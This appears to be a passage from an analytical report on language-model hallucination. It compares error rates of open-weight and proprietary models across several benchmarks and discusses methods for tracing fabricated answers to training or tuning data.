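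Tuning can affect error rates as much as model family does. In Lin and colleagues' study, versions of Llama 2 70B built from the same pretrained model had biography scores ranging from 33.2 for Meta's chat version to 53.1 for the base model prompted with examples. That 20-point range is about as large as the gap between Mistral 7B and Mixtral on HALoGEN's biographies. Testing only the chat version would probably lead someone to underestimate the factual knowledge in the base model.

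Testing base models with a few worked examples removes the differences in tuning and gives a better measure of knowledge. It reveals little about guessing, because base models have not yet learned when to decline, and proprietary developers rarely offer their base models. Another option is to apply one tuning recipe to several families. Chaduvula and colleagues did this with standard DPO, using the same preference pairs for all seven models. It lowered Qwen3 8B's error rate by 12 points but raised Qwen2 7B's by 6, so there is no constant effect to subtract. The models had also had different instruction tuning beforehand, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the pretrained family.

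## Open-weight and proprietary models compared in 2025 and 2026

Two studies from early 2026 compared open-weight and proprietary models. In one, proprietary models were about 8 percentage points more accurate on average. In the other, the two groups got references wrong about equally often. Much of this difference comes from which models each study put in each group.

### Descriptions of random subjects

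*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) draws its questions from Wikidata. A program picks a random entry, such as a person, a business or a painting, and prompts the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three specific details. For the actor Robin Williams, these were occupation, place of birth and children. Each correct detail earns one point. Before checking the details, the program compares the reply with Wikipedia's description of the subject, and a reply that differs too much scores zero. Declining to answer earns one point.

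The team gave each of 25 models ten sets of 150 questions and adjusted the scores for the estimated difficulty of each set. The ten proprietary models averaged 55.94%, and the seven open-weight models with at least 235 billion parameters averaged 48.32%. GPT-5 scored highest, at 65.60%. The best open-weight model was GLM-4.5, a predecessor of GLM-5.2. It scored 54.35%, higher than five of the ten proprietary models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

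The point for declining a question has a large effect on some scores. A program that declined every question would score about 33%, which is higher than the scores of six of the fifteen open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49% of the questions, which contributed about 16 percentage points to its score of 46%. But these points explain little of the gap between the groups. Without them, and ignoring the adjustment for difficulty, the averages would be about 50% and 44%.

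Robertson and colleagues also report two hallucination rates, but neither counts only false statements. The first is the share of attempted answers that differed too much from the Wikipedia description. It averages 13% for the proprietary models and 22% for the large open-weight ones. On this check, the program's verdicts matched those of human judges only 79% of the time, and the program could fail an accurate reply that emphasized other parts of the subject's life. The second rate counts a missing detail as a hallucination, so an accurate biography of Williams that left out the children would raise it. It averages 29% for the proprietary models and 35% for the large open-weight ones.

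### References on 101 topics

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. A program searched three databases for each of the 69,557 references and scored the best match from 0 to 100, mostly on the title but also on the authors and year. References that scored below 80 counted as hallucinated. By this measure, the hallucination rate was 42.3% for the five proprietary models and 41.3% for the five open-weight models.

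That one-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but only because the sample is so large. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.01. The test also treats every reference as independent evidence, although each group had only five models, so it cannot show whether other models would give the same result.

The table also gives the rates at a looser cutoff of 65, which Naser used to check how much the results depended on the threshold.

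| Model | Weights | References | Scored below 80 | Scored below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Proprietary | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | Proprietary | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Proprietary | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | Open | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
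| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Proprietary | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Proprietary | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The group error rates pool all the references, so models that listed more references count for more. The two GPT-5 models had the lowest error rates but listed only about half as many references as the others. If every model counts equally, the average error rate is 37.1% for the proprietary group and 41.5% for the open-weight group, which puts the proprietary rate 4 points lower instead of 1 point higher. The three proprietary models other than the GPT-5 models average 50%.

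The cutoff has an even larger effect. Naser had a language model with web search check 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real. References in this range make up 58% of those counted as hallucinated, so most of the references counted as hallucinated are probably real papers with some details wrong. Only 6% bore no detectable resemblance to any publication in the databases. If the cutoff is lowered to 65, the average hallucination rate is 17% for both groups when every model counts equally, and GPT-5-mini's lead over Llama 4 Maverick shrinks from 22 points to less than 3.

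Even this tie is weak evidence of how well the two groups recall references, because the totals combine prompts that asked for papers from memory with prompts that supplied a list of real papers to choose from. The rate was 74% for requests for recent papers and 55% for foundational ones. Both are well above the overall rate of about 42%, apparently because choosing from a list produced fewer errors.

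Error rates depended far more on the subject than on whether a model's weights were open. They ranged from 27% in AI to 50% in structural engineering, probably because much more of the AI literature is freely available online. Among proprietary models, OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 56.8% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

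Claude 4.5 Haiku's last place is surprising, because its guess rate on AA-Omniscience was only 26%. A difference in prompts may explain this. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that declining is better than a wrong answer. When asking models to recall papers, Naser told them to list only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight, so a model that could recall only three real papers could not follow both instructions.

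In a control condition, the prompt told the models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 replies contained a citation. Naser also concludes from this that asking models for citations causes them to fabricate, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction.

A practical way to screen references from either kind of model is to check whether they recur across runs or models. In the audit, references that a model gave in only one of three runs of the same prompt matched a real paper 29% of the time, compared with 89% for those that appeared in at least two runs. Titles that only one model gave were real 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that at least three models gave. This screening probably favors famous papers, since several models are more likely to have learned them.

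### How the choice of models changes the gap

The two studies tested very different proprietary models. Naser left out very large systems such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, so all five proprietary models were cheaper ones with names like "mini", "nano" and "Haiku". Naser's open-weight group, however, included DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2.5, which were among their developers' largest models. KGHaluBench compared large open-weight models with a proprietary group that included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

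KGHaluBench's published scores make it possible to see what happens with other groupings.

| Models included | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary, without the three cheaper models | 7 | 58.6% |
| All proprietary | 10 | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 49.7% |
| Open-weight, at least 235B | 7 | 48.3% |
| All open-weight | 15 | 38.1% |

The three cheaper proprietary models lead the large open-weight models by only 1.4 points. This is close to the near-tie in the citation audit, although the tasks differ. At the other extreme, the remaining seven proprietary models lead the full set of open-weight models by about 20 points. Robertson and colleagues reasonably chose a comparison between these extremes, excluding small open-weight models but keeping the cheaper proprietary ones. HALoGEN's earlier conclusion in favor of closed models was based on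 only two of them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Results also vary more within each group than between the group averages. In KGHaluBench, scores ranged from 46% to 66% for proprietary models and from 39% to 54% for large open-weight ones, while the averages were 8 points apart. In the citation audit, rates ranged from 11% to 57% for proprietary models and from 29% to 49% for open-weight ones. The groups may still differ on average, but with this much overlap, whether a model is open-weight or proprietary is a poor guide to its individual results.

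The five highest scores in KGHaluBench all belonged to proprietary models, and GPT-5 scored 11 points higher than the open-weight GLM-4.5. Someone who wanted the most knowledgeable model of 2025 therefore had good reason to choose a proprietary one. The distinction was less informative further down the ranking, where the open-weight Kimi K2 scored 53% and the proprietary GPT-5-mini scored 50%.

### AA-Omniscience in late 2026

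Both studies tested models that are now old. At the start of November 2026, proprietary models from Google and Anthropic had the three highest net scores on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis gives all three net scores, Carbon's guess rate and Fable 5.1's accuracy. The other figures in the table follow from the formulas. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy at the "max" setting is at most 66%, because the same model at the slightly lower "xhigh" setting ranked third for accuracy with 66%.

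| Model and setting | Accuracy | Guess rate | Wrong-answer share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max, with fallback) | 66% or less | about 53% or less | about 18% or less | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max, with fallback) | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |

The settings control how much computation a model uses for reasoning before it answers. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 would answer about nine more correctly than Carbon but would also give about 17 more wrong answers, which is more than four times as many as Carbon. Both models are proprietary and among the best available.

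Guess rates varied just as widely among open-weight models on the first version of the test, where GLM-5.2 guessed far less often than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Knowing whether a model was open-weight or proprietary would have barely helped to predict its guess rate.

Proprietary models had a clearer lead in accuracy. DeepSeek V4 Pro was one of the two leading open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' general index in June. Its accuracy was roughly 10 points below that of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released the previous November. This compares only one pair of models, but it agrees with KGHaluBench's finding that the most knowledgeable models are proprietary.

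### How far open-weight models trail in general ability

Several groups have estimated how many months the best open-weight models lag behind the best proprietary models. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* covers January to May 2026 and uses an index that combines many tests. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on models up to October 2025, was three months.

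*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found a similar lag. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures grow every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

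Open-weight models lag further behind proprietary ones on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, analyzed 17 benchmarks and found open models roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. This may be because developers of open-weight models train more on material that resembles public tests, but the private benchmarks may also measure different abilities.

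AA-Omniscience has both public and private questions. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' net scores on the two sets and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. Leaked questions are therefore unlikely to explain much of the ranking at launch, but they could become a problem as later models train on the public questions.

The size of the gap also depends on the tests in the index. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 60 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 a score of 54. In June, after a revision of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed them at 55 and 43. The gap had doubled from 6 to 12 points in less than two months, most likely because of the revision. By 1 September, newer releases had changed the gap again, and Mozilla put the best open model three points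 behind the best proprietary one.

None of these lags can be read as a difference in factual error, because the indexes give a lot of weight to reasoning, programming and work with software tools. Li found that newer models are much better at reasoning than older ones of the same size but store few, if any, additional rare facts. An open-weight model could therefore catch up on a general index within months and still store fewer facts. Its guess rate could be higher or lower, depending on how its developer tuned it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's general score matches an earlier score of Fable 5.1, but this is no reason to expect it to match Fable 5.1's 68% accuracy on AA-Omniscience.

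### Other differences between the groups

Developers of open-weight models often spend much less on training than developers of proprietary models. Epoch AI estimates the computation used to train many models, measured in arithmetic operations. The table lists these estimates alongside KGHaluBench scores for five models.

| Model | Weights | Training computation | KGHaluBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
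| Grok 4 | Proprietary | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 63.7% |
| Grok 3 | Proprietary | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 52.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | Open | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 54.4% |
| Kimi K2 | Open | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 52.9% |

xAI used more than a hundred times as much computation to train Grok 4 as was used for GLM-4.5 or Kimi K2. Some of Grok 4's lead may come from this extra computation, which xAI would have had whether or not it released the weights. But computation does not predict scores precisely. Grok 3 took about 80 times as much computation as GLM-4.5 and scored only 3 points higher, while Llama 3.1 405B took almost nine times as much as GLM-4.5 and scored 2 points lower.

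Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, about a year before GPT-5, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, so a comparison that includes it also partly compares older training methods with newer ones. The other large open-weight models with release dates in Epoch AI's data are much closer in age to the proprietary models, so age probably explains only a small part of the gap on KGHaluBench.

How often a model declines to answer depends partly on its tuning. In KGHaluBench, among OpenAI's proprietary models, GPT-4.1 declined 0.3% of the questions and GPT-5-mini declined 50%. Among open-weight models, Kimi K2 declined 0.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B declined 56%. OpenAI released gpt-oss 20B in the same month as GPT-5-mini and may have tuned them similarly. If so, a model's developer and generation are a better guide to how often it declines than whether its weights are open.

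### Models and deployed services

A proprietary service can use more than one model. The Claude entries in the AA-Omniscience standings are labeled "default fallback", which means a second model can answer when the first does not. Artificial Analysis was using the label by June, when it scored Claude Fable 5 at 60 on its general index with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Opus 4.8 alone scored 56. Mozilla also notes that the scores for Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol are for deployed systems with fallbacks.

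A fallback makes it harder to attribute an error rate to one model. arrowtsx.dev gave Fable 5 a guess rate of 48% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 36%. If the first figure came from the combined system, and Opus 4.8 handled a tenth of the questions that the system failed to answer correctly, guessing at its usual rate, then Fable 5 alone would have a rate of about 49%. If Opus 4.8 handled half of them, that rate would be 60%. The combined figure is the useful one for customers, who receive the combined system's answers, but it could mislead a researcher who wants to know how size or training affects guessing.

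Search makes an even bigger difference to what users see. Naser tested models without search and expects systems that can look up papers to invent references less often. Many commercial services include search, but anyone can connect a search tool to an open-weight model. Comparing a proprietary service with search to an open-weight model without it would mostly measure the effect of search. A fair test would give both models the same documents and tools, or none.

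### Repeating a test

Anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can retest it years later, but a developer can withdraw a proprietary model at any time. KGHaluBench at least lists dated versions, such as the GPT-5 release of 7 August 2025, so later readers know which version produced each score.

According to arrowtsx.dev, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026. Artificial Analysis still listed the model at the top of the general index that month but noted that it was unavailable, so for a time outsiders could not rerun the tests behind the highest score in the table.

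A model with fixed weights can still give different answers. Robertson and colleagues ran the open-weight models through Nebius, a commercial hosting service, with default settings. A host can compress a model's weights to save memory or change the software that runs it, and either can alter some replies. Word choice in many models is also partly random. A researcher needs the host's settings as well as the weights to repeat a result closely.

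The tests themselves change too. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its grading in August, scores rose slightly, so a model's score could improve even if its answers stayed the same. KGHaluBench generates new questions from Wikidata for each run, which makes it hard for developers to train on them, but scores from different runs are based on different questions. By contrast, Naser published the full set of references, so other researchers can apply a different cutoff or a better matching program to the same replies, as they can with DefAn.

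## Tracing fabrications to their causes

Regrading saved replies can correct an error rate, but it cannot show what caused a particular false reply. Suppose a model tells a programmer to install a software package that does not exist. The model may have learned the name from a web page, combined parts of real names, or picked the name up during tuning. To prove that a web page was responsible, researchers would have to retrain the model without that page and check whether it still gave the name. Retraining a large model for each error would cost far too much, so most researchers search the training text instead.

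### Matching false statements to training text

Ravichander and colleagues traced some of the errors in HALoGEN to their causes. In what they call a type A error, the training text contains the correct fact but the model still gets it wrong. In a type B error, the text contains the false statement, or a true one that becomes false out of context. In a type C error, the text contains neither the correct fact nor the false statement. An error can be both type A and type B, since a large collection of web pages may contain both the fact that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and the conspiracy theory that he was born in Kenya.

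They first looked for software packages that eight models had invented. Only OLMo's training data is public, so for the others they searched C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, or OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web text used to train GPT-2.

| Model | Text searched | Invented packages found |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma (its own training data) | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama 2 7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
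| Llama 2 13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama 2 70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama 3 8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

Ravichander and colleagues classify the names they found as type B errors. They read matching pages for five packages per model and found that some names belonged to modules inside a single project. Others were functions, classes, deprecated packages or parts of programs in other languages.

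Some names on the list were not errors. Programmers install Django REST framework as "djangorestframework" but import it as "rest_framework", so a program that imports "rest_framework" is correct. The list also includes "your_module" and "your_project_directory", which look like placeholders for the user to replace. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, corrected a similar mistake in a study of five newer models. Of the 121 Python package names that all five had apparently invented, 26 came only from correct import statements.

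In the second study, Ravichander and colleagues traced HALoGEN's impossible meetings between historical figures. They took 100 false accounts from each of OLMo, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, and counted an error as type B if both names appeared anywhere in the same document. Type B errors were rare even by this loose standard, so the models probably did not copy the meetings from their training text. The prompt is a more likely source, because the phrase "the famous meeting" implies that one took place.

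In the third study, models named the wrong college for US senators. For the Llama models, C4 often contained a Wikipedia article with the correct college, so these count as type A errors. The models may have failed to store the fact or failed to recall it, and the search cannot distinguish the two. The question itself may also have led to the errors, because no senator fits the state and college it specifies. A model that has already answered yes may then name a senator whose real college it could have recalled if asked directly.

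### How much a match proves

Using the substitute collections probably undercounts type B errors and overcounts type C errors, because a name missing from C4 may still be in Llama's training data, and OpenWebText is likely only a small part of GPT-4's. The samples are also small. The 95% interval for GPT-4's 13 of 25 packages runs from about 34% to 70%, which includes every other rate in the table except Llama 3 70B's.

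Even when a name is in a model's own training data, the model may not have learned it there. We would also need to know what share of plausible package names appear in the same text. We could estimate this by searching Dolma for names that other models invented in reply to the same questions but OLMo did not. If 35% of those names were in Dolma, OLMo's 38% would be almost no evidence about the cause, but it would be much better evidence if only 5% were.

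In Churilov's study, 54 of the 104 names that all five models invented are one edit away from a registered package, so they could be misspellings. But the two registries in the study hold about five million names, so a made-up name can easily resemble one of them by chance. Allowing two edits raises the count to 81, but Churilov considers this looser test uninformative.

### When models share a wrong answer

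Two models that give the same wrong answer may have learned it from the same place. Li tested for this with 400 questions from the fifth and sixth of the seven difficulty tiers. For each pair of models, Li took the questions that both had answered wrongly, leaving out refusals, and calculated

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{questions with the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions both answered wrongly}}$$

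Among pairs from different developers with at least ten such questions, the median score was 0 and the mean 0.02. The pair GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro scored 0.56. Li treats a score of 0.30 or more, together with a large overlap in correct answers, as a sign that two models share the same weights. A score between 0.10 and 0.30 suggests a common ancestor, and a lower score suggests separate training. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same answer to eight of nine questions, and Anthropic describes 4.1 as an update made by further tuning.

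The near-zero median also suggests that most wrong answers to these questions are guesses. Developers collect much of the same web text, so if most of the errors came from widely copied false statements, models from different developers should often repeat the same ones, but they rarely do. Some errors could still come from false pages that only one developer collected.

A high score is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show how two models came to give the same answer. They could have the same weights or have been trained on the same source pages, or one could have been trained on the other's output. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored between 0.36 and 0.50 with models from four other developers, and Li suspects that Baidu trained it on output from several models. Two models could also match by chance if one answer is an especially natural guess, such as a round number for a founding year.

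The counts are often too small for a firm conclusion about a single pair. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 scored 0.09 (three matches in 33), and one more match would have changed their classification from "separate training" to "common ancestor". Li also compared about 14,000 pairs from different developers, so some will score highly by chance. GPT-5 and Grok 4 matched on eight of 21 questions, but Li does not think this rules out an innocent explanation.

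Multiple-choice tests make shared errors much more common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, pairs with the same developer or architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and architectures.

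This agreement could come from shared training text or from wrong options that look right to anyone with partial knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A tester could separate the two explanations by asking the same questions without options and checking whether the models still made the same error.

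In Churilov's study, the models invented package names while answering open-ended programming requests, so they could not have agreed by choosing from the same list of options. All five invented the same 104 names, about 5% of all the invented names. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of these from tutorials that use informal names and formed others by extending real naming conventions. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the largest overlap of any pair, 344 of 1,005 names, and Churilov cannot tell which explanation applies. Naser's citation audit found that titles named by several models were usually real, but these shared inventions show that package names need to be checked against the registry even when models agree.

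The 2024 research that Churilov repeated found that 21.7% of the packages named by open models were invented, compared with 5.2% for commercial models. The five newer models that Churilov tested had rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model among them, had a rate of 4.8%.

### Searching and changing open training data

Researchers don't need a substitute collection when a model's own training data is public. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a public tool that compares an OLMo model's reply with the model's full training data, including the tuning data, and shows documents that contain the same words. The tool can show that a false sentence was in the data, but the model may also have learned the claim from documents that worded it differently.

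How often a question's wording appears in the training data is, on its own, a weak guide to whether a model will answer it wrongly. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of training text for the RedPajama models and counted how often phrases from general knowledge questions appeared in it. In a random pair of one correctly and one wrongly answered question, the correctly answered one had the more common wording only about 60% of the time. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor. Adding the phrase counts to this probability raised one error detector's accuracy on TriviaQA from 77.3% to 78.1%. Very common answers were often wrong, perhaps because the model fell back on stock phrases.

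Influence functions attempt to estimate what would happen if a passage were missing, without retraining the model. Up to a constant factor, the influence of a training passage $z$ on a statement $z'$ is

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, which is lower for more probable text. Each gradient $\nabla L$ is the rate at which the loss on one text changes with the parameters, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss. A high score means that, without $z$, the model would probably give $z'$ a lower probability. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. $H$ is also too large to calculate exactly.

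Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested these estimates against retraining in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models with and without the passages that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, to confirm that the model had learned it from those passages. They then checked whether the passages received high influence scores. High-scoring passages were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. The paper also cites a study of 7B and 35B models in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30% to 55% of cases.

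Researchers can test a tracing method on invented facts because they know which document contains them. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) further trained nine open-weight models on made-up encyclopedia articles. A tracing method had to find the article that supported an answer among others that covered the same subject but lacked the crucial fact, so matching the subject was not enough to identify the source. Their method put the right article in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best existing search method they tried.

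Experiments that change the training data give more direct evidence. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes fine-tuning runs that varied how many facts appeared only once. Models fabricated less when there were fewer of these singletons, which is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument. Repeating a small part of the training examples also reduced fabrication, significantly in six of eight set-ups. At best, the two methods cut fabrication by 40% without lowering accuracy.

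Removing text can also show that a model depends on it. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which models learned fewer facts about people or things after researchers removed or anonymized mentions of them. But in other work they cite, models still recalled some facts when no document mentioned the subject and the answer together. The models may have inferred these from related facts or typical answers, which a search only for documents that mention both would miss.

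### False statements learned during tuning

Even a complete search of the pretraining text can miss the cause of a fabrication, because models also train on text they write themselves. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied reinforcement learning on factual questions, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. In their illustration, a model's reasoning places Mount Everest in Arizona, then corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer. Because the answer earns a reward, training makes the whole text more probable, including the false claim.

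They trained six open models and collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question with the false claim as one of four options, then tested saved versions of the model. If $a_t$ is 1 when version $t$ chooses the false claim and 0 otherwise, the memorization score is

$$m = \text{average of } a_t \text{ after the claim appeared} \; - \; a_t \text{ just before}$$

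The score averaged 4.83 percentage points across all models and both datasets, compared with 0.17 for false statements that the models produced on questions left out of training. Claims retracted in the reasoning scored about as high as the others. The models also became less likely to abstain on questions about the claims.

Atmakuru and Goyal point out that choosing a false claim from a list differs from volunteering it. They also measured the probability of each false statement given the original question, and found that it rose sharply after training on the statement. A gain of about five points is modest, but between 25% and 55% of the reasoning sentences contained a false claim, so there were many to learn.

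The experiment shows how tuning can make a passing mistake more likely to recur, though it does not explain why the model first placed Everest in Arizona. Someone who searched only the pretraining text would find no source for the claim and could blame overgeneralization in pretraining, even though tuning had reinforced the mistake.

### What each study design can establish

Comparisons of finished models rarely separate the causes of error, as an invented example shows. An 8B model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 90% of the rest, so it gives 63 wrong answers. An 80B model answers 50 correctly, but its developer also tuned it to decline more often. It guesses on 40% of the rest and gives 20 wrong answers. Suppose that size affects only accuracy and tuning affects only the guess rate. We can then work out how many wrong answers the two missing combinations would give:

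| Size | Tuned to answer | Tuned to decline |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 63 | 28 (not tested) |
| 80B | 45 (not tested) | 20 |

The two tested models differ by 43 wrong answers. Under the assumption, greater size prevents 18 of these errors if both models are tuned to answer (63 to 45), but only 8 if both are tuned to decline (28 to 20). Without the assumption, the tested results fit almost any explanation. Size alone could account for the whole difference if the untested 80B model also gave 20 wrong answers, and tuning alone could account for it if the untested 8B model gave 20.

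A table of models from many developers can show which model makes fewer errors on a given test, but it is the weakest basis for explaining those errors because the models differ in size, training text, tuning and age all at once. Adding models helps only if these features vary independently, and often they don't. In Dasu and colleagues' study of impossible programming requests, for example, all the small models were older than the large ones.

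Comparing sizes within one family is better because it removes many of these differences. But a developer may train the larger models for longer, tune each size differently, or train the smaller ones on the larger ones' output. There are also few sizes to compare. Smith and colleagues had only three to six models per family and treated their within-family results as descriptive.

When models are tuned from the same base model, such as Mistral-Instruct, Zephyr and OpenHermes, pretraining cannot explain the differences between them. The remaining explanations are the example answers used in tuning, the training method, the length of the replies, and how the test handles their format. Comparing these models does not measure the effects of size or pretraining text.

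Training runs that change only one factor give the strongest evidence of cause. Gekhman and colleagues did this by varying the share of unfamiliar facts in the tuning data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* describes a stricter version with invented facts, which could not have been in the model's earlier training data. The researchers taught a model two sets of facts and withheld a third. They then tuned it on questions about one known set, mixed with different shares of questions about the withheld set, and tested it on the other known set.

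Two runs with the same data can end differently by chance, so the effect has to appear in several runs. A single change can also have side effects. For example, removing every document about a bridge also removes their information about the river and the town. Most of these experiments use small models, and the effect may be weaker or stronger in a large commercial one.

A controlled experiment shows that a factor can cause fabrications, but not that it caused a particular fabrication in another model. To show the latter, a researcher would need the other model's training data and a way to repeat the relevant part of its training. Outsiders with enough computing power could attempt this for OLMo, but only the developers could do so for GPT-4 or Llama 3.
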